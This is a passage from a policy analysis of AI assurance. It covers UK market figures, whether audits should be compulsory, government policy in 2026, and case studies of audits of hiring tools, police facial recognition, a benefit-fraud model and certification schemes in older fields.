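When a voluntary certificate works, sellers of the worst systems don't apply, so auditors mostly examine the systems that need auditing least. In a hypothetical market of 100 equally used tools, suppose each of the 50 good ones wrongly rejects 10 applicants a year and each of the 50 bad ones wrongly rejects 100. If all the good tools and none of the bad ones are certified, auditors have examined half the tools, but those tools account for only 500 of the 5,500 wrongful rejections, or 9%.

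Certification could still reduce harm if auditors never saw a bad tool. If 40% of the employers using bad tools switched to certified ones, wrongful rejections would fall by about a third, from 5,500 to 3,700. Employers would switch only if they cared about what the certificate measures. They may care more about how quickly a tool produces a shortlist, since the applicants it wrongly rejects are not its customers.

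Economists call such effects on outsiders externalities. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, which summarises the consultancy's work for DSIT, lists them among the market's four main barriers, along with unequal information, uncertainty and poor coordination. For example, an audit might cost £20,000, save the employer £15,000 and save its applicants £30,000 in lost wages. It would be worth doing for society, but an employer that considered only its own costs and savings would not buy it.

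In theory, employers could solve the problem by treating the lack of a published audit as a bad sign. If every good developer published one, employers would suspect the rest, and the better developers among those would have a reason to publish too, until only the worst had not. This only works if employers know that bias audits exist and expect a good developer to have one. More than a third of business leaders are unfamiliar with them, so a developer without one loses few sales.

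### How large the market is

The government's figures for the assurance market are less informative about coverage than they look. In November 2024 DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. Of these, 84 specialised in assurance, 225 were AI developers, 182 sold it alongside other services, and 33 had built it for their own use of AI. Only the 84 specialists offered assurance as part of their core business, and they contributed £0.36 billion of the market's £1.01 billion.

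The foreword to the UK government's 2025 roadmap repeats the figure of 524 ("over 524 companies"), but the introduction gives 161 "UK-based assurance firms" from the same 2024 analysis. The roadmap doesn't explain the difference. The smaller number might leave out firms with headquarters abroad, or it might count only firms that researchers had found by name, with 524 as an estimate of the total. No combination of the published categories (84, 225, 182 and 33) adds up to 161. The 84 specialists are the best starting point for estimating how many independent assessors an employer could hire, though some diversified firms would also qualify.

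DSIT presented the 84 specialists as a sign of rapid growth from the 17 found in a 2023 government study. Some of that increase may reflect a more thorough search or a wider definition.

The £1.01 billion is gross value added, which is roughly what the firms sold minus what they spent on goods and services from other firms. A firm that sells £1 million of audits and spends £400,000 on software and contractors has added £600,000. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025) describes the £1.01 billion as revenue, but revenue would normally be higher.

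The two forecasts for 2035 rest on different assumptions, so the increase from one to the other is not evidence that the market's prospects improved in the ten months between the documents. The earlier forecast, £6.53 billion, assumes that the market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its current barriers remain. The later one, £18.8 billion, assumes that the UK overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower forecast requires growth of about 18% a year and the higher one about 30%.

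Ministers have been unclear about these assumptions. In the foreword to the 2024 report, the technology secretary wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", although the forecast did not depend on new action. A ministerial statement from the day the roadmap was published says the market could be worth "as much as" £18.8 billion (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but the roadmap's foreword says "over" £18.8 billion.

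Even an accurate forecast would not measure safety. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning that demand for it rises with the use of AI. If the number of AI systems grew fivefold while spending on assurance tripled, the market would look successful, but spending per system would have fallen by 40%. Spending could also fall because software made good audits cheaper, and coverage might then improve. The share of high-risk systems that an independent assessor examined in the past year would be a better measure, but the government doesn't publish that figure.

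### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory audits is that they reach sellers who would never volunteer. They also stop a careless developer from undercutting a careful one by saving the cost of an audit. A legal requirement would make random assignment and pooled fees workable. The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) asked the government for a three-year plan to introduce mandatory assurance standards. The government's roadmap a year later relied on voluntary measures.

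Making audits compulsory can also lower their quality. A company that buys an audit voluntarily may want to learn something from it, but one that buys an audit only because the law requires it has every reason to look for the cheapest auditor who will pass it. Gujarat's pollution audits were compulsory but unreliable until researchers changed the rules for choosing, paying and checking the auditors. A British law that required audits but let developers choose and pay the assessor would have the same flaw as Gujarat's original scheme.

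There may also be too few assessors. If each of the 84 specialist firms could carry out 50 bias audits a year, they would complete 4,200. The UK has about 1.4 million private businesses with employees, and if 1% of them used an AI hiring tool, 14,000 would need an audit. The law could require one audit of each developer's tool instead of one for each employer, but that would miss differences between employers in cut-off scores and applicants.

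A fixed cost is also harder on small companies. £20,000 is trivial for a bank but might be more than a small employer spends on recruitment software in a year. Finally, Parliament would have to specify in law what an audit must measure while experts still disagree about it, and amending a law usually takes longer than revising a standard.

Illinois has avoided some of these problems by regulating very few companies. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. It is the first American state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. These developers can easily afford an audit, and a small number of expert assessors could cover all of them.

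The Illinois law is a weaker template for AI in ordinary use, because an audit of the company behind a language model would not cover the tools that others build on it. Assessors also lack some of the methods they need, and a legal requirement can't supply them. Brundage and colleagues thought that even in the best audits in early 2026, assessors had to take much of what a frontier company said on trust. Until the first audits take place, nobody can say whether the requirement has made these companies safer.

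Mandatory audits are easiest to justify when they are narrow and cover high-stakes decisions about people who cannot choose the system, such as job applicants. The UK could start with large employers, require them to report pass rates in a standard form, and have a regulator recheck a random sample. This would reach developers who avoid voluntary audits without forcing every small company to hire a specialist, though its effect would still depend on someone acting on the results.

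### The government's position in late 2026

The UK government has not ruled out an AI law, but it has no date for one. Its 2024 King's Speech promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The MPs identified ten gaps, including that companies' safety claims are not independently verified and that there is no legal power to see their models. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

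Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote to the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

In October the government also proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This power could help officials check frontier developers' claims, but it would not require ordinary deployers to commission audits.

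On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that countries should agree on common principles before passing further national legislation. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their November 2027 summit (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The proposal covers human oversight, openness by developers, independent evaluation of risks and directing AI towards beneficial uses. Burnham accepted that countries might need to introduce safeguards before then because AI is developing so quickly.

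The human rights committee had asked for something much wider. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for a law covering the whole AI supply chain and a single regulator to enforce it. The government's reply on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators. An employer with a CV-screening tool therefore still has to assess the risks to applicants' data and obey the Equality Act, but does not have to let an independent assessor compare how the tool treats men and women.

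## What audits of deployed AI have found, and what changed afterwards

In the best-documented cases from Britain and abroad, auditors of deployed AI usually found faults, and organisations corrected some of them. Nobody has published a comparison of the harm people suffered before and after the audits in any of these cases.

### The ICO's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that develop or provide AI recruitment tools. All of them had agreed to take part. The auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed staff and examined records. The methods set out in the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) do not include running test CVs through the tools, so the auditors mostly learned about bias from the companies' own monitoring.

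The audits still found many faults. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others scraped information from millions of profiles on job sites and social media, often without the candidates' knowledge. One company said it kept profiles for a year but restarted the year whenever it updated them, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. Another had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, reasoning that it was "at least better than random".

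The most serious fault for anyone relying on a bias audit was that several companies guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The ICO found that these companies generally could not show that the guesses were accurate enough to monitor bias. Suppose a CV-screening tool passes 40% of group A and 30% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the software misclassifies 20% of each. The pass rate will be 38% for people labelled A (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30%) and 32% for people labelled B. The impact ratio will appear to be 0.84 instead of 0.75. A developer using the American four-fifths rule, as many of these companies did, would wrongly conclude that its tool had passed.

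The ICO made 296 recommendations. According to its executive summary, the companies accepted all of them, but the detailed figures are 97% accepted and 3% partially accepted. A company accepted a recommendation by setting an action, which it might not have completed. The ICO went back to certain companies where significant risks remained and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its recommendations, but it did not publish how many they had finished.

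The companies gave the audits 9.0 out of 10 for helping them reduce privacy risks. That is encouraging, but a company could give a high rating to an audit that did nothing for applicants. The ICO did not compare how applicants were treated before and after the audits, for example by checking whether a tool's pass rates for men and women had moved closer together.

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily told the ICO how they used automation in hiring. Many said they asked developers about bias testing, ran their own trials or reviewed bias every month. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes a growth in good practice in line with its 2024 recommendations. The earlier audits may have contributed to this, but the comparison is weak. Those audits covered developers rather than employers, and the later project relied heavily on what employers reported.

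In *Recruitment rewired*, its report on the second project, the ICO also concluded that many employers were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and without all the safeguards that data protection law requires for such decisions. One employer used a chat-based assessment that rated candidates red, amber or green. The ICO saw no evidence that the employer regularly checked these ratings for accuracy or bias, or tracked how often recruiters offered jobs to candidates rated red. Without these checks, an employer cannot show that its recruiters catch wrongful rejections.

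### Police facial recognition

British police forces can compare a photograph of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the software that does this, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. NPL examined how accurate the software is and whether it works equally well for different groups (National Physical Laboratory, 2025).

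NPL uses two main measures. The true positive identification rate is the share of people with a photograph on file whom the software correctly identifies. The false positive identification rate is the share of people without a photograph on file for whom the software suggests a match. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, explains both measures for a different system.

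When police search for someone who is not in the database, facial recognition can still suggest a match, which is a false positive. At a low setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. Among black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

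A false suggestion does not lead directly to an arrest, because a trained operator looks at the candidates first and officers need to investigate before they act. But even if operators rejected nine out of ten false suggestions in every group, about 55 of the black people and probably none of the white people would remain under suspicion. The operators' job is also harder than that rejection rate implies, because the software picks out people who resemble the suspect.

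The size of the gap depends on the match threshold. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and suggests a match only if the score reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold removes false suggestions but also some correct ones. In autumn 2024, after NPL had found the bias, police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce it, but they soon reversed the decision. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces had complained about getting fewer potential suspects. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

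The higher threshold removed possible matches from about 420 of every 1,000 searches. Some of those matches would have led police to the right person and others to an innocent one, and the overall figures don't show how many of each there were. The forces' loss was real, since unsolved crimes also have victims. But the forces could see the leads they were losing, while the people spared a false match would never know and had nobody to argue for them.

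People who might have objected did not have the findings until the Home Office published the final report in December 2025. NPL had shared its initial results with the Home Office in March 2024, according to a written answer from Sarah Jones, a Home Office minister, in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). According to another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers learned of the bias in October 2024 and the Home Office received the final report in April 2025.

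The ICO learned of the fault only about a week before publication, some 20 months after the Home Office did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. NPL had detected the fault, but the organisation that commissioned the test decided whom to tell.

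Officials reissued training and updated impact assessments, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). These may help operators reject false suggestions, but they don't change the software's error rates. The more thorough correction is a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, which NPL also tested. It identified everyone correctly and made no false suggestions for any group across a range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

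That is an excellent result, although by the rule of three, finding no false positives in 1,000 independent searches for a group would still be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 0.3%. The benefit also depends on when forces start using the new algorithm. In March 2026, two years after NPL's first findings, an MP was still asking when that would happen.

Nobody yet knows whether the old software led to wrongful arrests. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, but nobody can calculate the number of false suggestions without knowing how many searches were for people outside the database. Quinn, a technology journalist, reports that police and crime commissioners said no case of harm had come to light, but that this was "more by luck than design". The Home Secretary has asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's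 *Police* (2026), a minister confirmed that the inspectors will consider whether any wrongful arrests have occurred or are likely to have occurred. This is the only one of the British cases in which someone has the job of tracing a measured fault to the people it may have harmed.

### The benefit-fraud model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to flag suspicious applications for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. Staff then review the flagged applications. The department carried out a fairness analysis in February 2024, and the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it through a freedom of information request.

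The Guardian reported in December 2024 that the analysis had found statistically significant differences in how the model selected people for investigation, depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department redacted details that would have shown which groups fared worse, and it had not analysed differences by race, sex or several other protected characteristics.

The DWP kept using the model. It concluded that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a member of staff always made the final decision. That reasoning is incomplete, since an investigation can delay payment to a legitimate applicant, and people apply for an advance because they can't wait.

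The differences alone don't prove that the model was unfair either, because an accurate model will flag more applications from a group that submits more fraudulent ones. The share of legitimate applications flagged in each group is more informative. If the model flags 3% of legitimate applications from one age group and 5% from another, then for every 10,000 legitimate applicants in each group, 300 in the first and 500 in the second would face an unnecessary review. The department could then measure how many days each of them waited. Without those figures, outsiders can tell that the DWP detected a difference but not how much harm it caused.

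### New York's Local Law 144

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor compare its results by race and sex every year. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. It does not have to fix anything the auditor finds, and the law sets no limit on the gap between groups' results.

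The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could therefore use identical CV-screening software and only one would need an audit. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes how the city narrowed the law's scope after lobbying by large employers and software vendors. The city also moved the duty to commission an audit from the vendors to the employers.

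For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The search and a follow-up survey of employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used AI to screen applicants, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't check whether the law applies to an employer, so they can't calculate a rate of non-compliance, a situation the study calls "null compliance". The sample consisted mainly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for warehouses or restaurants.

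Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but there is good reason to doubt that New York's hiring tools were mostly fair. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers could not establish why.

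Withholding a bad audit can cost an employer less than publishing it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day for withholding results, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost more, and a published audit would give the claimants evidence.

Fines were also unlikely, since the city relied on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least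 17 potential problems.

The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including training staff and asking some companies to demonstrate their tools. Better enforcement should produce more published audits, but it will not make employers change an unfair tool unless the publicity or the risk of a lawsuit persuades them to.

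Groves concludes that the law failed to curb unjust hiring. There is strong evidence that it failed to get many audits published, but neither study measured hiring. *Null Compliance* argues more cautiously that nobody can tell whether discrimination rose or fell, because nobody knows which employers use the tools or how applicants fared before the law. Groves says the law also had some benefits, because it gave auditors a standard test and some companies adopted wider safeguards that they might otherwise have neglected. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Its New York applicants no longer face any unfairness in the tools, but whether they are better off depends on the recruiters who replaced the tools.

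Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell people when they use AI in those decisions. An Illinois employer that learns of an unjustified gap therefore has a legal reason to close it. Cunningham and Witt (2026) compare the two laws.

### The Gender Shades audits

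Some companies have corrected their systems without any law requiring it. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people in photographs as male or female. The audit used photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

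Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper. All three companies had released new versions, and each had greatly reduced its error rate for darker-skinned women. The researchers also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
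| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is unusually good evidence that an audit led to a correction. Face-analysis software was improving quickly at the time, so the three companies might have released better versions anyway. But the high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that general progress was not enough, and that public criticism made a difference. The comparison is weaker because the researchers did not test Amazon and Kairos in the first audit, and those two companies might have started from an even worse position.

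The companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used, so they could have improved their results more on official portraits of politicians than on ordinary pictures. The researchers measured errors in a test, not harm to people. A misclassified photograph might lead to an irrelevant advertisement or a humiliating refusal at a security gate, depending on how a customer used the software. The audits no longer show how well the products work, but they remain one of the few cases in which researchers tested the same companies' AI before and after publicly naming them.

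### Recalls of medical devices

A medical device recall is a public record that a company had to correct something. Researchers writing in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. They linked 60 of the devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. A disproportionate share of the recalled devices had no published evidence from testing on patients or their data.

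Many of these devices reach the American market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, which often doesn't require a clinical study. The researchers' findings are consistent with the view that testing before release would catch faults that hospitals now discover in use. This is some of the more relevant foreign evidence for British policy, because it concerns deployed AI in a field where failures are recorded.

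The link could have other causes, however. A large manufacturer whose devices are in thousands of hospitals will receive more fault reports than a small one, whether or not either has validated its product. Manufacturers might also run clinical studies only on certain kinds of device that are less likely to fail. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a device can be recalled for an error that injured nobody, while one that misses tumours may never be recalled if the problem goes unnoticed. To show that validation prevents harm, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of patients whose care involved validated devices with those of patients whose care involved similar devices that had not been validated.

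### Do the assurance tools themselves work?

A few researchers have examined the checklists, questionnaires and frameworks that assessors use, rather than particular AI systems. A review led by Blaine Kuehnert found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. Somebody may have tested a few of these tools elsewhere, but a company choosing one would have little evidence to judge it by.

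Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to do better by piloting a framework of their own on two real systems. An assessor using it works through four steps:

1. Identify the people responsible for the system, from senior managers to its users, along with the people it affects.
2. Interview them about each stage of the system's life, and collect its data, code and documents.
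3. Grade each part of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for the process and its results.
4. Write a report with an overall grade and recommendations.

One pilot covered a large company's software for tagging business documents. The interviews revealed that managers had pushed for the project with little evidence that it was feasible, partly to show that they were doing something with AI. The developers had not adequately consulted the staff meant to use it. The other covered a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. A staff member there wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

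A test of pass rates alone would have missed these useful findings. They came too late to help in the first pilot, because the company had already decommissioned the software. The researchers also designed their grading scheme using interviews from that project and then applied it to the same project, so it was bound to fit reasonably well. Only the housing pilot tested the framework on a project that had not been used to design it.

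Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. They acknowledge that they did not collect data on the systems' results, such as the models' recorded performance, or interview anyone from the communities affected. Six experts in auditing and governance reacted favourably to the framework, but they judged it from an interview and a ten-minute presentation. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. A university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance, partly funded the work. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though the results are too modest to suggest much bias.

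Kim and colleagues also describe how to properly test whether the framework works. Assessors would apply it to some systems chosen at random, help the organisations carry out the recommendations, and follow those systems over time alongside others assessed with a different method or not at all. The researchers considered such a study beyond the scope of their paper.

### Why some faults get fixed

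Taken together, the cases suggest that detection is the easiest part.

| Case | Fault found | Correction | Harm before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recruitment tools, UK | Improper use of data and unreliable bias monitoring | Companies accepted nearly all recommendations, but the number completed is unknown | Not measured |
| Police database search, UK | Far more false matches for Asian and black people | Police raised the threshold and then reversed the change, and the Home Office sought a replacement | Inspectorate asked to look for wrongful arrests |
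| Benefit-fraud model, UK | Differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality | The DWP kept using the model | Not measured |
| Local Law 144, New York | Few low ratios in published audits | Not required by the law | Cannot be measured from the published audits |
| Gender Shades | High error rates for darker-skinned women | Three named companies cut their error rates | Test errors only |
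| AI medical devices, US | Faults in 60 devices | Recalls | Not measured |

What organisations stood to lose probably explains much of the difference in how they responded. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ could fix their software and sell a better product. A higher threshold would have protected people from false matches, but police forces would have lost leads. A New York employer that published an unfavourable audit risked a lawsuit. An assessor who wants a finding to lead to action should therefore ask what the organisation would lose by correcting the problem, and whether anyone can force it to do so.

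Fixes are also more likely when the organisation that receives the finding controls the system. A face-analysis company could release one new version to all its customers, but a New York employer usually rents its hiring tool and can't retrain it. The employer can cancel the contract or change how much weight it gives the score, but Local Law 144 doesn't require the vendor, which could repair the tool, to act.

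Publicity seems to have helped in some cases, though its effect can't be separated from other causes. Gender Shades named the companies and published numbers that were easy to understand. In the police case, the Home Office knew about the bias for well over a year before the public did. It had begun work on a replacement by the time it published the findings, so publicity was not the only reason it acted. But the regulator and the affected communities could not argue for the higher threshold when police chiefs were deciding whether to keep it.

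These cases can't show how often audits lead to corrections, because most AI audits are private. A developer that fixes its CV-screening tool after a confidential audit has little reason to announce that the tool used to be unfair, and one that ignores the audit has even less reason to publish it. The New York employers that paid for audits and kept them secret could have fixed their tools or ignored the findings.

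## What certification and inspection achieved in older fields

Researchers have studied certification and inspection in other fields for decades, and some have measured whether fewer people got hurt. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for an AI audit. The results from other fields are a useful guide to what AI assurance might achieve, but many of them don't separate the effect of a scheme from selection effects, which are differences between certified and uncertified organisations that existed before certification.

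Comparing certified factories with uncertified ones can overstate the benefit of certification if safer factories are more likely to apply. Suppose certified factories have 4 injuries a year for every 100 workers and uncertified factories have 6, which a certification body could advertise as a one-third reduction. If the certified factories had 4.5 injuries per 100 workers before they applied, and the others had 6 all along, certification can account for at most 0.5 of the 2-injury difference. The other 1.5 is a selection effect. Selection can also hide a benefit. If factories tend to apply after a serious accident, the certified ones may look more dangerous than the rest even though certification helped them.

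### Certificates for management systems

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, most closely resembles older standards for managing quality, safety and pollution. All of these standards require an organisation to have certain procedures without setting a limit on the harm it may cause.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that had adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard with similar companies that had not. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

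Some of the difference in survival is probably a selection effect, because a company that expects to close soon has little reason to pay for a certificate. Matching can adjust for differences that researchers can measure, such as size, but not for how good the managers are. The injury results are weak evidence of a safety benefit for the same reason, and because a fall in injuries without a fall in their cost could mean that only minor injuries became rarer. ISO 9001 is about the quality of products and services, so a large effect on injuries would have been surprising.

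OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, is a fairer test because it was a standard for managing workplace health and safety. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined whether certified US workplaces were safer and, if so, why. The data came from some of the world's largest certification companies and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to an earlier version of the study, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*

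The researchers found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. A buyer could therefore treat the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace, but would overestimate the scheme's benefit by simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces.

The main doubt is whether something other than certification reduced injuries at these workplaces. A new director who cared about safety might have applied for the certificate and also replaced the old machines, in which case injuries would have fallen even without the certificate. Employers also report their own injury figures, and a certified employer might record injuries differently.

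Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, reached a similar conclusion about 211 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. Safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved more after certification than they would have expected without it. The gains were larger at firms with complex operations in which a fault at one step quickly affects the next. This might be encouraging for AI systems that pass their output to one another, but these companies also chose when to apply, so the study has the same weakness.

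The evidence on whether ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, reduces pollution is mixed. In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American industrial facilities and found that certified ones reduced their toxic emissions more than similar uncertified ones. They adjusted for the fact that facilities chose whether to join, but they relied on emissions data that the facilities reported themselves. In 2007 Philippe Barla studied pulp and paper mills in Quebec and found that certification did not reduce the suspended solids in their waste water. A facility can meet ISO 14001 by setting itself modest targets, which may explain why results differ between industries and pollutants.

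### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The British government has made a much stronger claim for Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme it launched in 2014. The scheme covers five precautions against common cyber attacks: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who has access, and protection against malware. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. At the higher level, called Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also checks a sample of the organisation's computers. Certificates last a year.

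In October 2024 the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. Her speech, published by the UK government as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, presented this as proof that the scheme improves security. The National Cyber Security Centre, which runs the scheme's technical side, uses slightly different wording in its *Cyber Essentials FAQs*, applying the 92% to organisations with the scheme's "controls in place".

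The figure compares two groups of organisations that differ in more than their certificates. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), written by a company that sells certification, mentions that many providers bundle insurance with the certificate, often for free. A small charity that received a policy this way may be an unlikely target for hackers, and may forget it has cover. A company that bought its own policy may have done so because it knew it was at risk.

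Suppose certified organisations would have had 60% fewer incidents than others even without the five controls, because they are smaller or more careful, and are half as likely to claim for an incident. If the controls then prevented 60% of the remaining incidents, certified organisations would make 8% as many claims as the others (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08). The advertised reduction in claims would be 92%, although the controls had prevented 60% of the incidents that would otherwise have happened.

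These numbers are invented, but the real figure does seem to depend on who is in the comparison. According to CyberSmart, the scheme's official evaluation cites an earlier estimate of 80% fewer claims, from the NCSC's 2023 annual review. A rise from 80% to 92% means that certified organisations' claims fell by more than half relative to everyone else's within about a year. A change in the mix of insured organisations, or chance variation in a small number of claims, is a more likely explanation than the five controls becoming that much more effective.

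The controls probably do prevent some attacks, because they close weaknesses that criminals are known to use, and selection would have to be extremely strong to explain the whole 92%. But nobody can work out the size of the effect from this comparison. In a survey included in the evaluation itself, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 80% of respondents agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack. But they had chosen to pay for the certificate, and most of them could not observe the loss they were asked about.

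Clark also argued that organisations suffer fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require those suppliers to have the certificate. This is some evidence that the certificate helps, but organisations that require it are probably careful in other ways too.

National attack figures can't show whether the scheme protects the organisations that join it, because so few have joined. By February 2024, only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate. Even if certification had stopped every attack on them, the national total would hardly have changed. The low uptake does show that the scheme has not protected the country as a whole, but critics can read too much into comparisons like the one in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, which contrasts the government's praise for the scheme with record levels of cyber attacks.

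### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random from lists of workplaces in dangerous industries, so employers' own choices could not create a selection effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

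The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* explains that the researchers compared changes over time in the two groups. Suppose both groups started with 10 injuries per 100 workers, and the rate then fell to 8 in the inspected group and 8.8 in the other. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the inspections with the full drop of 2, but the rate would have fallen by 1.2 without them. The inspections would therefore have prevented 0.8 injuries per 100 workers, or about 9% of the 8.8 that would otherwise have occurred.

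The real reduction was also about 9%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms also had 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the control group. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or firm survival. The cost figure is probably less precise than the injury figure, since a few very serious injuries can account for much of the total.

The inspections may have lowered the reporting of injuries rather than the number of injuries, since an employer might discourage workers from reporting after an expensive inspection. The researchers reduced this problem by using compensation claims, which injured workers have a financial reason to make. The estimate might also understate the effect of the whole inspection system, because uninspected employers knew they could be inspected next and may have taken precautions too.

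The same researchers later studied a much larger federal programme. It inspected the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Their results, published in 2023, showed that each randomly assigned inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9%. They estimated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where it was likely to prevent the most injuries.

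This is the strongest evidence here that an outside check can reduce harm, because two studies found similar results. The effect was worthwhile but modest, since about nine in ten of the injuries still happened. The inspectors could order employers to correct hazards and fine those that broke the rules, so the studies do not show what the visits would have achieved if they had led only to a written report for the employer.

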